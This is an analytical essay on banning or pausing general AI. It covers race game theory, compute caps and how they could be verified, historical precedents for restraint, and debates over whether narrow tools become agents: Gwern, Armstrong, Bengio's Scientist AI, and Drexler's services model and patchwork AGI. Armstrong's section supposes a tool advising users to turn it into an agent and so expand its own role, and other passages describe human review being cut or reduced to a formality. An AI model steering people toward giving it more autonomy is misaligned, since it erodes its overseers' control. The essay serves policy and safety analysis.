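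A conditional pause is easier to adopt than a ban, because people who hope for general AI and people who fear it can both vote for it. But it gives the company nearest to the threshold a strong reason to lobby the authority that decides whether the pause applies.

### The race as a two-player game

Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. They argue that a country that stops alone will lose to one that continues. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when this argument holds.

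Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to build general AI or hold back. The table gives invented payoffs for each combination of choices, with A's first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 4 for building, so it builds. If B builds, A gets 1 for holding back and 2 for building, so it still builds. B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice.

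Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium only if building alone is worth no more than 3. Governments could bring this about in several ways.

The two states might come to fear general AI. Let p be the probability that it causes a catastrophe that leaves both with 0, whoever built it. Building alone is then worth 4(1 − p). If p is above 25 per cent, that is less than the 3 each state gets when both hold back. If a catastrophe counts as −10 instead, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent. A government's choice therefore depends heavily on how likely and how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. But fear isn't enough to make A hold back if it expects B to build anyway. In this example, A faces the same danger either way, and by building it at least avoids falling behind. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both build, and each state will hold back only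 if it believes the other will too.

Inspections can provide that belief, and they also make cheating less attractive. Suppose that inspectors catch a secret project with probability q, early enough to stop it, and that sanctions reduce the cheat's payoff to 1. The expected payoff from cheating is then 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. This is less than 3 if q is above one third, so with these payoffs inspectors could miss more than half of secret projects and still deter cheating.

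Governments can also make restraint more rewarding. If narrow AI delivered much of what people want from general AI, such as new medicines and cheaper energy, the payoff from mutual restraint might rise from 3 to 3.5. Inspectors would then need to catch only one secret project in six. Good narrow tools help sustain a ban because a society that has them gains less by breaking it.

Finally, the states may face the choice repeatedly. If A builds this year, B can respond by building in every later year. A then gets 4 once and 2 every year after that, compared with 3 every year for holding back. With these numbers, A does at least as well by holding back if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But the threat of retaliation works only if B can still carry it out after A has built. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If the first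 state to succeed gained a permanent advantage, the other could never retaliate, so the threat would not deter either state from building.

Real states are not symmetrical, and there are more than two of them. The leader gives up more by stopping, though a freeze also preserves its lead. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a review of a debate among people worried about AI, describes a "surgical pause" in which the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous and resumes just before its rival catches up. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for slightly less than two years. The best Chinese models are now only some months behind, so by this reasoning a pause without China could last only months.

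Companies within one country are in the same position as the United States and China, but their government can change their incentives by law. If building general AI can lead to 20 years in prison, few executives will do it just because a competitor might. No authority can impose such a law on either state, so a domestic ban is a much easier problem than an international one.

### How long a ban might last

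A ban that governments adopt still has to survive elections, wars, economic crises and changes of leader. If, for illustration, the chance of collapse were a constant 2 per cent a year, the ban's chance of lasting 50 years would be 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would be about 61 per cent, and at 5 per cent about 8 per cent.

A 2 per cent annual risk of the ban failing might be an optimistic estimate. If ten countries could build general AI and each independently had a 0.2 per cent chance of starting in a given year, the combined risk would already be about 2 per cent. For the ban to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, the combined risk would have to stay near 0.2 per cent a year.

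The risk would also change over time. It might fall as people got used to the ban and as companies that might have broken it moved into other business. But general AI would become cheaper to build, which would push the risk up. A second calculation shows how quickly this could happen.

Many proposals would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Suppose general AI initially needs a thousand times as many operations as the cap allows, and better algorithms divide that requirement by three every year. General AI could then be trained within the cap after ln(1000)/ln(3) years, or about 6.3. If better algorithms divided the requirement by only 1.3 every year, the cap would last about 26 years.

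The rate of algorithmic progress therefore matters a great deal. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is close to threefold progress a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large models much more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other improvements they could account for came to less than a hundredfold in total, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

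| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | How long the cap lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times | Halving every five months, the fast end of Ho's range | 4 years |
| 3 times | Close to Ho's central estimate | 6 years |
| 1.8 times | Halving every 14 months, the slow end of Ho's range | 12 years |
| 1.5 times | Upper limit for gains that do not depend on scale, from Gundlach | 17 years |
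| 1.3 times | A slower rate, for comparison | 26 years |

A cap would keep models small, so the slower rates may apply. A ban would also slow research by closing the laboratories that test new methods on large models. But both studies cover a period when people did almost all the research. If AI systems that remained legal could search for better algorithms, progress might be faster than any rate in the table.

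The factor of a thousand is at least as uncertain. The AI agents of late 2026 easily meet Aguirre's weaker standard for AGI, so full AGI may not need much more computation than companies have already used. If it needed only ten times as much as the cap allowed, threefold yearly progress would close the gap in about two years. A regulator could keep lowering the cap, but to offset that progress it would have to cut the cap to a thousandth of its original level within about six years.

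Cheaper hardware makes a cap on computation more affordable to break, even though the cap still allows the same number of operations. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. The cost of building general AI then falls about fourfold a year, and a secret project that would cost $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in five years. The number of organisations able to pay for it would grow from a few governments and companies to thousands. Under these assumptions, the yearly risk of the ban collapsing would rise steeply.

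### How inspectors would verify a cap

Plans for a pause have long focused on hardware because inspectors can see a data centre but not an algorithm. Training a leading model also takes many thousands of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity and come from very few factories. Under these plans, as Alexander describes them, governments would monitor advanced chips at home and stop exporting them to countries that did not take part.

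The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, turned this into a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar Act. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would be legal under supervision. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, introduced in 2022, would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor. People could keep using today's AI applications.

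The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. A group of 16 such chips, running continuously at a typical efficiency, would need four or five years to carry out 10^24 operations, so somebody who stayed just under the chip limit could not break the training limit quickly. They could break it sooner by hiding several such groups and combining the results. Inspectors would therefore also need to know where the chips went after leaving the factory.

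Inspectors who find the chips must also find out how they are being used, because the same data centre can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the owner would later have to show inspectors a training history that explained the snapshots. Inspectors could rerun small parts of that history to check that the results matched. A company that had secretly trained a larger model would have snapshots it could not explain.

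*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, found that states could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods. Some are technical, such as security features in the chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them. Others rely on people, such as whistleblower protection programmes. If each method had a fair chance of catching a violation by itself, a violator would have to evade all of them. Three independent methods that each caught 40 per cent of secret projects would together catch 78 per cent, well above the one third required by the payoff table.

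However, engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of these devices. Baker and colleagues also limited their study to AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. If better algorithms made a few hundred enough, much of the proposed system would fail to detect the work. The draft treaty is meant to prevent this by also banning research that would make superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. That would keep the cap effective for longer, but governments would then have to police research as well as hardware, and research is harder to detect because it can be done without a large power supply.

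### What earlier restraint suggests

States have given up powerful technologies before. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected dozens of cases in which somebody delayed, abandoned or never built a technology that looked promising. He argues that people underestimate how often this happens because they remember the weapons that states built and forget those they didn't. But many of the forgotten projects had little to offer. The United States, for example, lost nothing of value by not building the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller had in mind. Four cases in which restraint was harder are more informative.

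| Technology | How useful was it? | How easily could others detect it? | How costly was it to give up? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Extremely, as a deterrent | Fairly easily, since production needs large plants and rare materials | High for states without a protecting ally | Most states that considered a weapons programme gave it up, but nine have the bomb |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Useful for weapons design | Very easily, from fallout and the explosion itself | Low, because states could test underground | The main powers stopped after a treaty in 1963; France and China continued for years |
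| Ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs) | Very, in refrigerators and sprays | Easily, from samples of air | Moderate, and lower once industry had substitutes | Almost complete phase-out |
| Biological weapons | Limited, because they are hard to aim and control | With great difficulty, since laboratories look alike | Low | Most states complied with a ban from the 1970s, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme |

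The ban on CFCs is the clearest success, partly because emissions could be detected. When emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists noticed the change in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The ban on biological weapons required states to give up something less useful, but it failed badly in the Soviet Union because nobody could check compliance.

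General AI would probably be more useful than anything in the table, perhaps even nuclear weapons, since it could add to a country's wealth as well as its military power. For the same reason, a country that gave it up would lose a lot. At present it is about as easy to detect as a nuclear programme, but it would become harder to detect as the necessary data centres shrank, whereas nobody has found a way to make a uranium bomb with a thousandth of the uranium. Maas himself notes that AI lacks some features that made restraint easier in the past. Several abandoned technologies would have taken many years to pay off and had no profitable uses along the way, whereas AI companies earn money from each new model.

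Narrow AI could make a ban on general AI easier to accept by providing a substitute, as underground testing did for the ban on nuclear tests above ground. But the substitute could also make the ban harder to sustain. Underground tests let the nuclear powers continue their weapons programmes, and legal work on narrow AI might similarly produce chips, algorithms and trained engineers for anyone who later wanted to break the ban.

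Participants in the debate that Alexander reviewed drew opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. Gerald Monroe thought they showed that a pause is impossible, because many countries built the bomb. David Manheim, who favours a regulated pause, replied that arms treaties had partly worked, since fewer countries have the bomb than would have it without them. Both are right about the history, but a ban on general AI could tolerate fewer failures than those treaties. The world has lived with nine nuclear powers, so a treaty that limited the number was worth having. A single country or company that built general AI and let it spread would end the scenario, even if every other country had kept its promise. Manheim later conceded that the nuclear comparison had persuaded him a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought.

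### The objection that a lasting ban needs a police state

Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose, two other participants, argue that a ban that lasted would be worse than one that failed. Barnett expects better hardware and algorithms to make training general AI cheaper, so that more and more people can do it, until an ordinary computer is enough. A government that wanted to prevent this would then have to watch everyone who owned a computer and suppress publications about better methods. These controls would have to apply in every country, because a single country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. Barnett concludes that an indefinite pause would either collapse, perhaps with a sudden and dangerous jump in AI's abilities, or require increasingly harsh international pressure.

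Belrose expects trouble well before that stage. She predicts that illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad, that the least cautious researchers would join laboratories in countries without a ban, often working remotely, and that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a forbidden model. She also expects relations between countries with and without a ban to become hostile. She cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of a ban, who wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". She thinks most such treaties fail, and that a successful one would need some degree of global tyranny.

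Manheim answers that most treaties do some good without fully achieving their aims, and that none so far has led to global tyranny. Alexander thinks it "silly" to worry about world dictatorship here, because the usual problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign them, or sign them and the treaties don't work. He expects that people who dislike AI enough to support a ban would stop supporting it once the ban interfered with their laptops.

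This reply makes tyranny less likely, but only by making the ban more likely to collapse, so Alexander in effect chooses the first of Barnett's two possible endings. He accepts this, noting that most participants thought any pause would be temporary. Using a forecasting tool whose estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was then about 2040, he found that even drastic limits on computing power could delay it only until about 2070.

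Alexander also offers a reason to doubt that lasting bans need extreme force. He notes that California has in effect banned much house building through planning rules, lawsuits and neighbours' objections, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a remarkably competent police state. A licensing system might similarly make general AI so slow and risky to develop that companies lost interest, without anyone searching private homes. But a block of flats can't be built in secret, and housing built in Nevada doesn't put California at a military disadvantage, so the comparison fits large AI companies in countries that enforce their own laws much better than it fits secret laboratories or rival states.

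The objection is therefore strongest against an indefinite ban. While general AI still needs large data centres, governments can enforce a ban by counting chips and inspecting a limited number of buildings, which intrudes on cloud companies but hardly on anyone else. On the figures above, that period might last from a few years to a few decades. After that, governments would have to expand surveillance greatly or give up the ban, unless people had by then learned to build general AI safely or no longer wanted it.

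## Whether narrow tools would stay narrow

Under a ban on general AI, the narrow tools that remain legal could still become agents, or they could take on more kinds of task until they were general. Only the second change would break the ban. High-speed trading programs, for example, are agents but have stayed narrow. A society could therefore keep its ban and still find that narrow agents had replaced most of its advisers.

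### Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools

Gwern argues that relying on tools is unstable, because people who use agents will beat people who use tools. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent works faster and more cheaply than a tool with a human operator.
2. A system that can choose actions also gets better at learning and at drawing conclusions.
3. People are free to use agents, and some of them will.
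4. In markets and in war, those who keep to tools lose to those who switch.

If all four hold, agents replace tools wherever they can do the job. Gwern thinks demand alone would push society toward agents, since people want results more than advice. A traveller, for example, wants a good route only in order to arrive. Gwern accepts that regulation or the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

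### What a human reviewer costs in speed

Gwern's case for the first premise rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. If human review takes a share h of the time and the software becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. In Gwern's trading example h is one half, which is why the whole process could never become more than twice as fast.

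Suppose a bank takes ten minutes to decide on a loan, five for the software and five for an employee who checks the result.

| Improvement in the software | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 5 minutes 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 11 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 5 minutes 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 101 times faster |

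With the reviewer in place, a hundredfold improvement in the software doesn't quite double the bank's pace. The last column shows that the gain from removing the reviewer grows as the software improves. A bank that sees little reason to drop its reviewers today may have a strong reason in five years, even if the reviewers are just as good.

That speed matters a great deal to a trading firm but hardly at all to a ministry that sets its budget once a year. Courts and welfare offices fall in between. No single case needs a decision within seconds, but an office with a long backlog can save wages and shorten waits if nobody has to read the files. The first premise is therefore strong in finance, advertising and war, and weaker in the institutions where people most want to keep control.

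### Whether choosing actions makes a system more intelligent

Gwern considers the second premise more important. If it is true, agents will also give better answers than tools, so even someone who wants only advice will have a reason to prefer an agent.

A simple learning problem shows why this might be so. Suppose a lender wants to find the income below which borrowers default, and this cut-off is perfectly sharp and could lie at any of a thousand levels. A program that learns from randomly chosen past loans needs on the order of a thousand examples to find it. A program that can choose its next example needs about ten, because it can test the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the cut-off, and repeat. But to learn this quickly, the program has to act on real people by deciding who gets a loan.

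In other fields a program can practise without affecting anybody. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. The finished program could still just suggest moves to a human player, so a society could let systems act during training and limit them to advice afterwards. This works for board games and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but less well for loans or prison sentences, where nobody has a reliable simulator.

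Gwern also describes tools that become more like agents while still only displaying suggestions. YouTube used to recommend whatever video a viewer was likely to watch next. It then adopted a method called REINFORCE, which also accounts for how a recommendation changes what people watch later. A researcher who worked on the change called it the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". Gwern considers Google Maps similar because Google probably tests variations on its users constantly and keeps those that increase use. Both systems remain narrow, and a person still makes the final choice, but the company has tuned the program to influence that choice.

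Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but denies that they will replace tools, because he expects the two to specialise. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a fixed collection of text, and little from learning to act. He compares the resulting predictor to a forklift, and the part that turns it into a chatbot or agent to a light adapter on top. At the time of GPT-3.5, he put the predictor's share of the training computation at 99.9 per cent.

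That share has since fallen, at least for some products. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a programming agent whose later training, mainly reinforcement learning (learning from the results of actions), used more computation than training the underlying predictor. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examined how best to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of training. When the budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for prediction, because reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent in a model with 20 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. In larger models, extra reinforcement learning often brought little or no gain on one of the main measures.

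Reinforcement learning may also be running into limits. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates from OpenAI's data that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are sparse, and that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they could not do before, however much computation they used to answer.

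Gwern's second premise thus looks stronger than it did when Barak replied, but learning to act still depends on a good predictor. Barak's picture also creates a problem for a ban, because his predictor is itself a general system that has learned from text on nearly every subject. If the adapter needs only a thousandth of the computation, anyone who has a legal general predictor can turn it into a general agent with little extra computation. A chess engine or a weather model doesn't create this problem, because no adapter would make it general.

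### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

Gwern's argument is about what users want. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that the tool's own advice could also lead users to turn it into an agent. Suppose somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself. For almost any goal, Armstrong argues, the best plan is then "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". This plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. A less explicit plan could have the user copy the tool's software into another program, or consult the tool so often and follow it so faithfully that the tool is in effect in charge.

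One reader objected that a tool told to do a limited job and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would carry on. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to build an agent. Another objection was that Google Maps does not direct people to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells, but Google Maps can only choose among roads. Armstrong's argument depends on the tool being able to consider plans that involve its own software, and few narrow tools can do this. A system that predicts hospital demand, for example, cannot propose a larger role for itself. The argument therefore applies mainly to general advisers. Even for those, Armstrong conceded that he had shown it only for a made-up case and that how far it extends to real systems was an open question.

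A third reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This version does apply to narrow tools. A hospital might have a program that lists supplies that are running low. Staff who find the lists reliable let the program fill in the order forms, then send orders below $500 by itself, and then orders below $5,000. The program is no smarter than before and still deals only with supplies, but it has become an agent.

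### Why general models displaced many specialised ones

AI tools have become more general for several reasons. Ten years ago, a company that wanted to translate contracts, sort complaints and summarise reports usually needed three programs, each trained on its own examples. A large language model learns these skills and many others from the same mass of text, so a new task may require only a new instruction. The developer can spread the cost of training over millions of customers, and each new version tends to perform better on many tasks.

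The philosopher Nick Bostrom foresaw part of this in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Gwern quotes. He thought it infeasible to write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, and that some tasks would change before the work was finished anyway. He also thought software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage.

Recent tests show how hard it is for specialised language models to stay ahead of general ones. *ELBench* (2026) compared models on educational tasks and found that two models specially trained for education led in neither of its two education categories. General models had matched or passed them within months through ordinary updates, probably because much teaching material is public and general models have already learned from it. On *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, 24 general models averaged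 37.3 per cent and four specialised in science averaged 25.0 per cent, though the general models may have been larger or better trained. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) is a fairer test because it compares a medical model with a general one from the same family. The medical model did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident.

Specialisation can still improve performance. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems about materials, extra training on the subject raised a fairly small model's score from 36.7 to 55.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

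### Where narrow systems still win

All the specialised models in these tests are general language models with extra training in one subject. Systems designed for a single kind of scientific data do far better against general models.

Protein folding, the task of working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is the clearest case. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested four leading chat models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on 180 proteins without letting them use other software. A perfect match would score 1. Depending on the set of proteins, the chat models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22, barely above the 0.14 to 0.15 for randomly generated shapes. ESMFold, a specialised program, averaged between 0.75 and 0.90 on the same proteins.

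Liu and colleagues also combined the two approaches by connecting a language model to a specialised folding program. The combination worked, but it did not fold proteins more accurately in any of their comparisons than a similar specialised system that bypassed the language model. The language model also became worse at other things, and its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent.

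Weather forecasting shows the same pattern. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), no agent based on a language model matches specialised AI models at predicting the weather. Such agents help with later tasks, such as interpreting warnings and organising the response. The main alternative to a specialised AI forecaster is another narrow system. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its traditional physics-based one since July 2025. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that the AI model is ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy, but that its raw forecasts are substantially less accurate.

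Narrow systems also take little computing power to run. In *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026), two specialised design programs used a negligible amount compared with agents built on general language models.

These results help explain which tools would stay narrow under a ban. Protein and weather models work with large sets of numbers that have their own structure, and training on more text does not help much. A small program can also calculate a credit score well. But judges, ministers and doctors also rely on letters, laws, reports and case histories, which are the material general models handle best. A welfare office whose program scores claims may want it to read the attached letters too, then draft replies, and then explain the relevant law. A supplier can meet each request most cheaply with a general language model. The pressure to make tools more general would therefore be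 strong in the offices that govern people but weak in laboratories.

General models can replace narrow systems as products without outperforming them. The chat models failed at folding proteins because they couldn't use other software. An agent with access to ESMFold can run it and report the result, so the narrow program is still used, but by the agent instead of a person.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

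Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, hopes to build a powerful system that has no goals and so never becomes an agent. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The core of its planned "Scientist AI" is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor is given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, and returns 0.05.

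Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. First, before training, software marks most texts as records that somebody said something, so the Predictor learns to explain why people make claims instead of imitating them. Second, the training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers, a condition LawZero calls consequence-invariance. A footballer who predicts that his own team will lose can make the prediction come true by playing badly, but the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so it would gain nothing by influencing events to match its predictions. Consequence-invariance would also rule out the kind of training that YouTube adopted for its recommendations.

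A separate program decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. If someone asks whether a certain recipe would produce a deadly toxin, the Predictor might put the chance at 55 per cent, but the user would not see that number.

The main result so far is a proof by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that under certain assumptions the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that fit the data about equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.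 Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and C to be modest, because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. No one has yet tested either expectation on a real Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to check them.

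Nobody can yet compare Scientist AI with agents in practice. LawZero has published design papers and an experimental study of existing language models, and it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These will first monitor other companies' AI systems and block harmful actions. The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* questions whether the method will work and argues that, if it does, it would probably fail in the same ways as agents.

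To address the worry that agents would outcompete a system that never acts, Bengio and colleagues propose putting the ability to act into separate code that people can inspect, while the Predictor only supplies probabilities. The whole system could then search databases or run programs, and its goals would be visible in the code. This might well be safer than an agent whose goals are hidden, but the whole system would still be an agent, which supports much of Gwern's point. The proof doesn't cover such systems, although LawZero is now working on them. If Gwern is right about learning, the Predictor may also be less capable, since its developers may not train it on the results of its own actions.

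Scientist AI would also be general, because its Predictor is meant to judge statements on any subject. Aguirre's Gates could allow a general adviser of this kind. A society that used it would still depend on a general system for advice.

### What the spread of agents shows

So far Gwern's prediction has held up better than the view that AI would remain a tool, because the leading models have turned from chatbots into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says this happened because users wanted agents and investors were excited about them. Safety worries did not prevent it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe", and notes that it has not come true. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that a system could in theory be highly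 capable without being an agent, but expects the most influential systems to be autonomous because companies want to spend less on human oversight.

This evidence is much more relevant to agency than to generality. The chatbots of 2024 were already general when companies turned them into agents, so their history cannot show that a narrow tool would become more general if it were turned into an agent.

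This evidence also comes from a market without a ban, where companies could legally sell agents and a firm that kept to tools had to compete with firms that did not. A ban removes Gwern's third premise, that people are free to choose. If the law binds all competitors equally and the government enforces it, a bank that keeps its reviewers loses nothing to its rivals, because they must keep theirs. The fourth premise then applies only to competitors beyond the law's reach, such as foreign companies and armies.

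The first two premises would still hold under a ban, so the temptation to break it would remain. Suppose a bank could save $10 million a year by secretly dropping its reviewers and had a 20 per cent chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to make this unprofitable. If better software raised the saving to $50 million, the fine would have to exceed $250 million. Gwern's argument therefore implies that the incentive to break the ban would grow, but not that the ban must fail, because a government can respond with better inspections and higher penalties.

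Gwern's military example is closer to a ban because it involves a stated commitment. The Pentagon insisted for years that a human would always take part in decisions to use lethal force. By 2019, according to Gwern, its policy papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. But unlike a bank under a national law, the Pentagon could change its own commitment, and it faced rivals that no American law could bind.

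Many narrow agents, including the trading program and the hospital's ordering program, would remain legal under both Aguirre's Gates and the Sanders-Casar bill, because neither proposal forbids a narrow system merely for acting without approval. All four of Gwern's premises still hold for the narrow systems these proposals allow, so by his argument many of them will become agents.

Where a law requires human review, companies could follow its wording and still gain most of the speed. In the loan example, a bank with software a hundred times faster needs three seconds for the calculation and five minutes for the review. If the reviewer spends only two seconds instead, the decision takes five seconds, which is 120 times faster than the original ten minutes. This is legal unless the law also specifies how carefully the reviewer must look.

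## Whether many narrow systems add up to general AI

Even if the law allowed only narrow AI systems, companies and ministries could connect many of them. A program that only forecasts hospital demand could be combined with programs for scheduling, ordering, translation and accounting, and together they might run much of a hospital. A larger network, known as patchwork AGI, might do most of what general AI could do. It would still formally comply with a ban on general AI, because each system in it would be narrow.

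### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a version of this idea at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He calls it Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program. In one of his examples, a translation program might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, law and history, but it would use that knowledge only to translate a text, and then its task would be over.

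In this model, generality belongs to the whole collection of services. Drexler equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new abilities, and argues that services can do this too. Drexler (2019) summarizes the claim in a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*: "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". Suppose a town wants a program that plans bus routes and none exists. One service interprets the request, others design, write and test the program, and another monitors it in use. No single service can do everything, but together they can develop whatever ability is missing.

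In Drexler's model, AI can also improve without an agent that rewrites its own code, which is what people who worried about superintelligence often imagined. He argues that AI improves through research and development, which consists of many separate tasks. If AI can automate human tasks in general, it can automate these, and AI will speed up its own progress. The system being improved does not have to do this work. For example, the maker of a self-driving car can collect data from the whole fleet, train a new version centrally, test it and send it out without any car modifying itself.

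A set of services also need not behave like one agent with one goal. Services can compete, and some can be used to criticise what others propose. A client who distrusts one service can use a competing one, which is impossible if a single agent provides everything. Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a system that acts like a single AGI agent, and that agent-like behaviour might also emerge unintentionally.

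A society with a ban might not have the full version of this, because the service that develops other services is AI that does AI research, which the Sanders-Casar Act would outlaw. People would have to build each new service themselves, so the collection would grow more slowly, but it could still become very broad.

### Objections to the services model

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), doubts that developers can train a separate system for every important job. To learn a chief executive's job by practice, a program would have to run thousands of companies for years, which nobody would allow or be able to afford. It would instead have to learn general skills on tasks that are easier to practice, then transfer them. If Ngo is right, the best AI service for such a job is itself a general system.

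Drexler can answer that nobody needs an automated chief executive. He argues that strategic decisions depend more on quality than on speed, so an AI system can propose options and leave people time to choose. This may keep a person in charge, but it doesn't solve Ngo's problem, because a program that proposes good strategies needs almost as much breadth as one that carries them out.

Critics have also pointed out that some people would pay a great deal for an agent they could just tell to make money, a demand that bounded services don't meet. Drexler thought AGI agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services could provide, but general agents have since spread, which is evidence against his view.

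Drexler expected developers to strip out abilities that a task does not need, because such abilities cost money. He predicted, for example, that an efficient translation program would never plan a vehicle's path. Protein and weather models still fit this expectation, but the leading language models both translate and plan. His expectation that AI would automate more and more of AI research has proved much more accurate, although general models do much of that work.

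### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, revives the idea and applies it to an economy of AI agents. It defines AGI as a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform, and argues that AGI could first appear as a network of agents, none of which meets that standard alone.

Their argument starts from the uneven skills of AI models. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail at an easy one. Developers also give agents different tools and instructions, which make each one better in its own field and often worse elsewhere. Businesses add to this variety because using the strongest model for every job would be wasteful, so they often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. The result is many agents with different strengths.

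Such agents can divide a job between them. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone:

1. Agent A receives the request and works out which parts the job has.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends in those figures.
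5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

Agent A is the orchestrator, which assigns the work and assembles the results. It can only do this if the agents can find each other and read each other's messages, which is why Tomašev and colleagues emphasize shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, and the later Agent2Agent protocol give programs a standard way to exchange requests and results. Connecting each of 100 systems directly to every other would take 4,950 links, but with a common protocol each system needs only one adapter.

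The last step concerns the cost of handing work over. While connecting agents and checking their work is expensive, few companies will do it and the network will stay sparse. Companies also have to reorganise before they benefit, as they did with electricity, so their measured productivity may fall at first. But if standards bring the cost close to zero, the network could become dense very quickly, perhaps before anyone has safeguards ready.

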